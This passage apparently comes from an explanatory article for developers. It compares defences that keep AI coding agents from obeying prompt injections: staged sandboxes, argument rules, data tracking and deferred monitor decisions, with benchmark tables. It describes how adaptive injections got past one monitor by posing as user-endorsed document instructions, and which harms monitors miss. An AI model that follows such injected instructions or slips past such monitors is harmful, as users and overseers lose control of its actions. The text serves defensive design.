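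When an automated attacker repeatedly rewrote its injections to get past KAIROS, 8.8% succeeded, compared with 52.4% without a defence. The successful attacks came from tasks in which the user told the agent to follow a document, and the deciding model treated the document's instructions as the user's own. This attacker could see only whether each attempt worked. An attacker who also knew the deciding model and its prompt would probably succeed more often.

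Waiting helps only if the harm becomes visible before the monitor decides. A malicious hook can be detected when it runs, but a subtle flaw in `prices.py` might pass every test and cause nothing suspicious until customers use the software, long after the monitor has released the change.

### Comparing the four additions

| Addition | What it can take into account | What it misses | Measured cost |
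|---|---|---|---|
| Separate stages | Which stage is acting, and what that stage may access | Harmful content passed between stages, and harm within one stage | About 5 ms per sandbox |
| Argument rules | The tool and its arguments | Effects inside scripts, and misuse of permitted values | Progent: about 15 times the model calls in one test. NOMOS: microseconds per check, and 8.3 percentage points fewer harmless banking tasks completed |
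| Data tracking | Which sources may have influenced an action | Changes to data inside programs and models, unless it labels nearly everything | FORGE: 21 to 51 percentage points fewer harmless tasks completed. ActPlane: 1.9% to 8.4% slower |
| Deferred decisions | Where values came from, and what the agent did afterwards | Harm that appears after release, and misleading answers | About 2 ms per file operation and 17.7% more tokens |

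Most of these figures come from different models and attacks. Hempel and colleagues did run three of the systems on AgentDojo with the same agent:

| System | Attack success | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% |
| KAIROS | 2.7% | 85.1% |

KAIROS's own designers ran this comparison with no one available to approve blocked actions, which particularly affects Progent because it relies on approval for expansions. CaMeL remains the best choice for someone who values security far more than finishing the task.

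The additions can work together, since an argument rule can use information about a tool call that isn't available to a monitor at the edge of a virtual machine, and the monitor covers scripts that the rule misses. For Dana's task, separate stages and a fixed push command take little effort because the steps are predictable. Full data tracking would add little because nearly everything the agent writes depends on code it has read.

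Dana can also defer the push without installing KAIROS. Sandlock can capture a command's file changes and show them before applying or discarding them, but it doesn't hold network requests. The harness could collect all the agent's edits this way and start the push only after Dana has read the diff. Dana would review the finished work once instead of answering dozens of approval prompts, but would still have to recognise a harmful line, which may be difficult if the attacker made it look like part of the repair.
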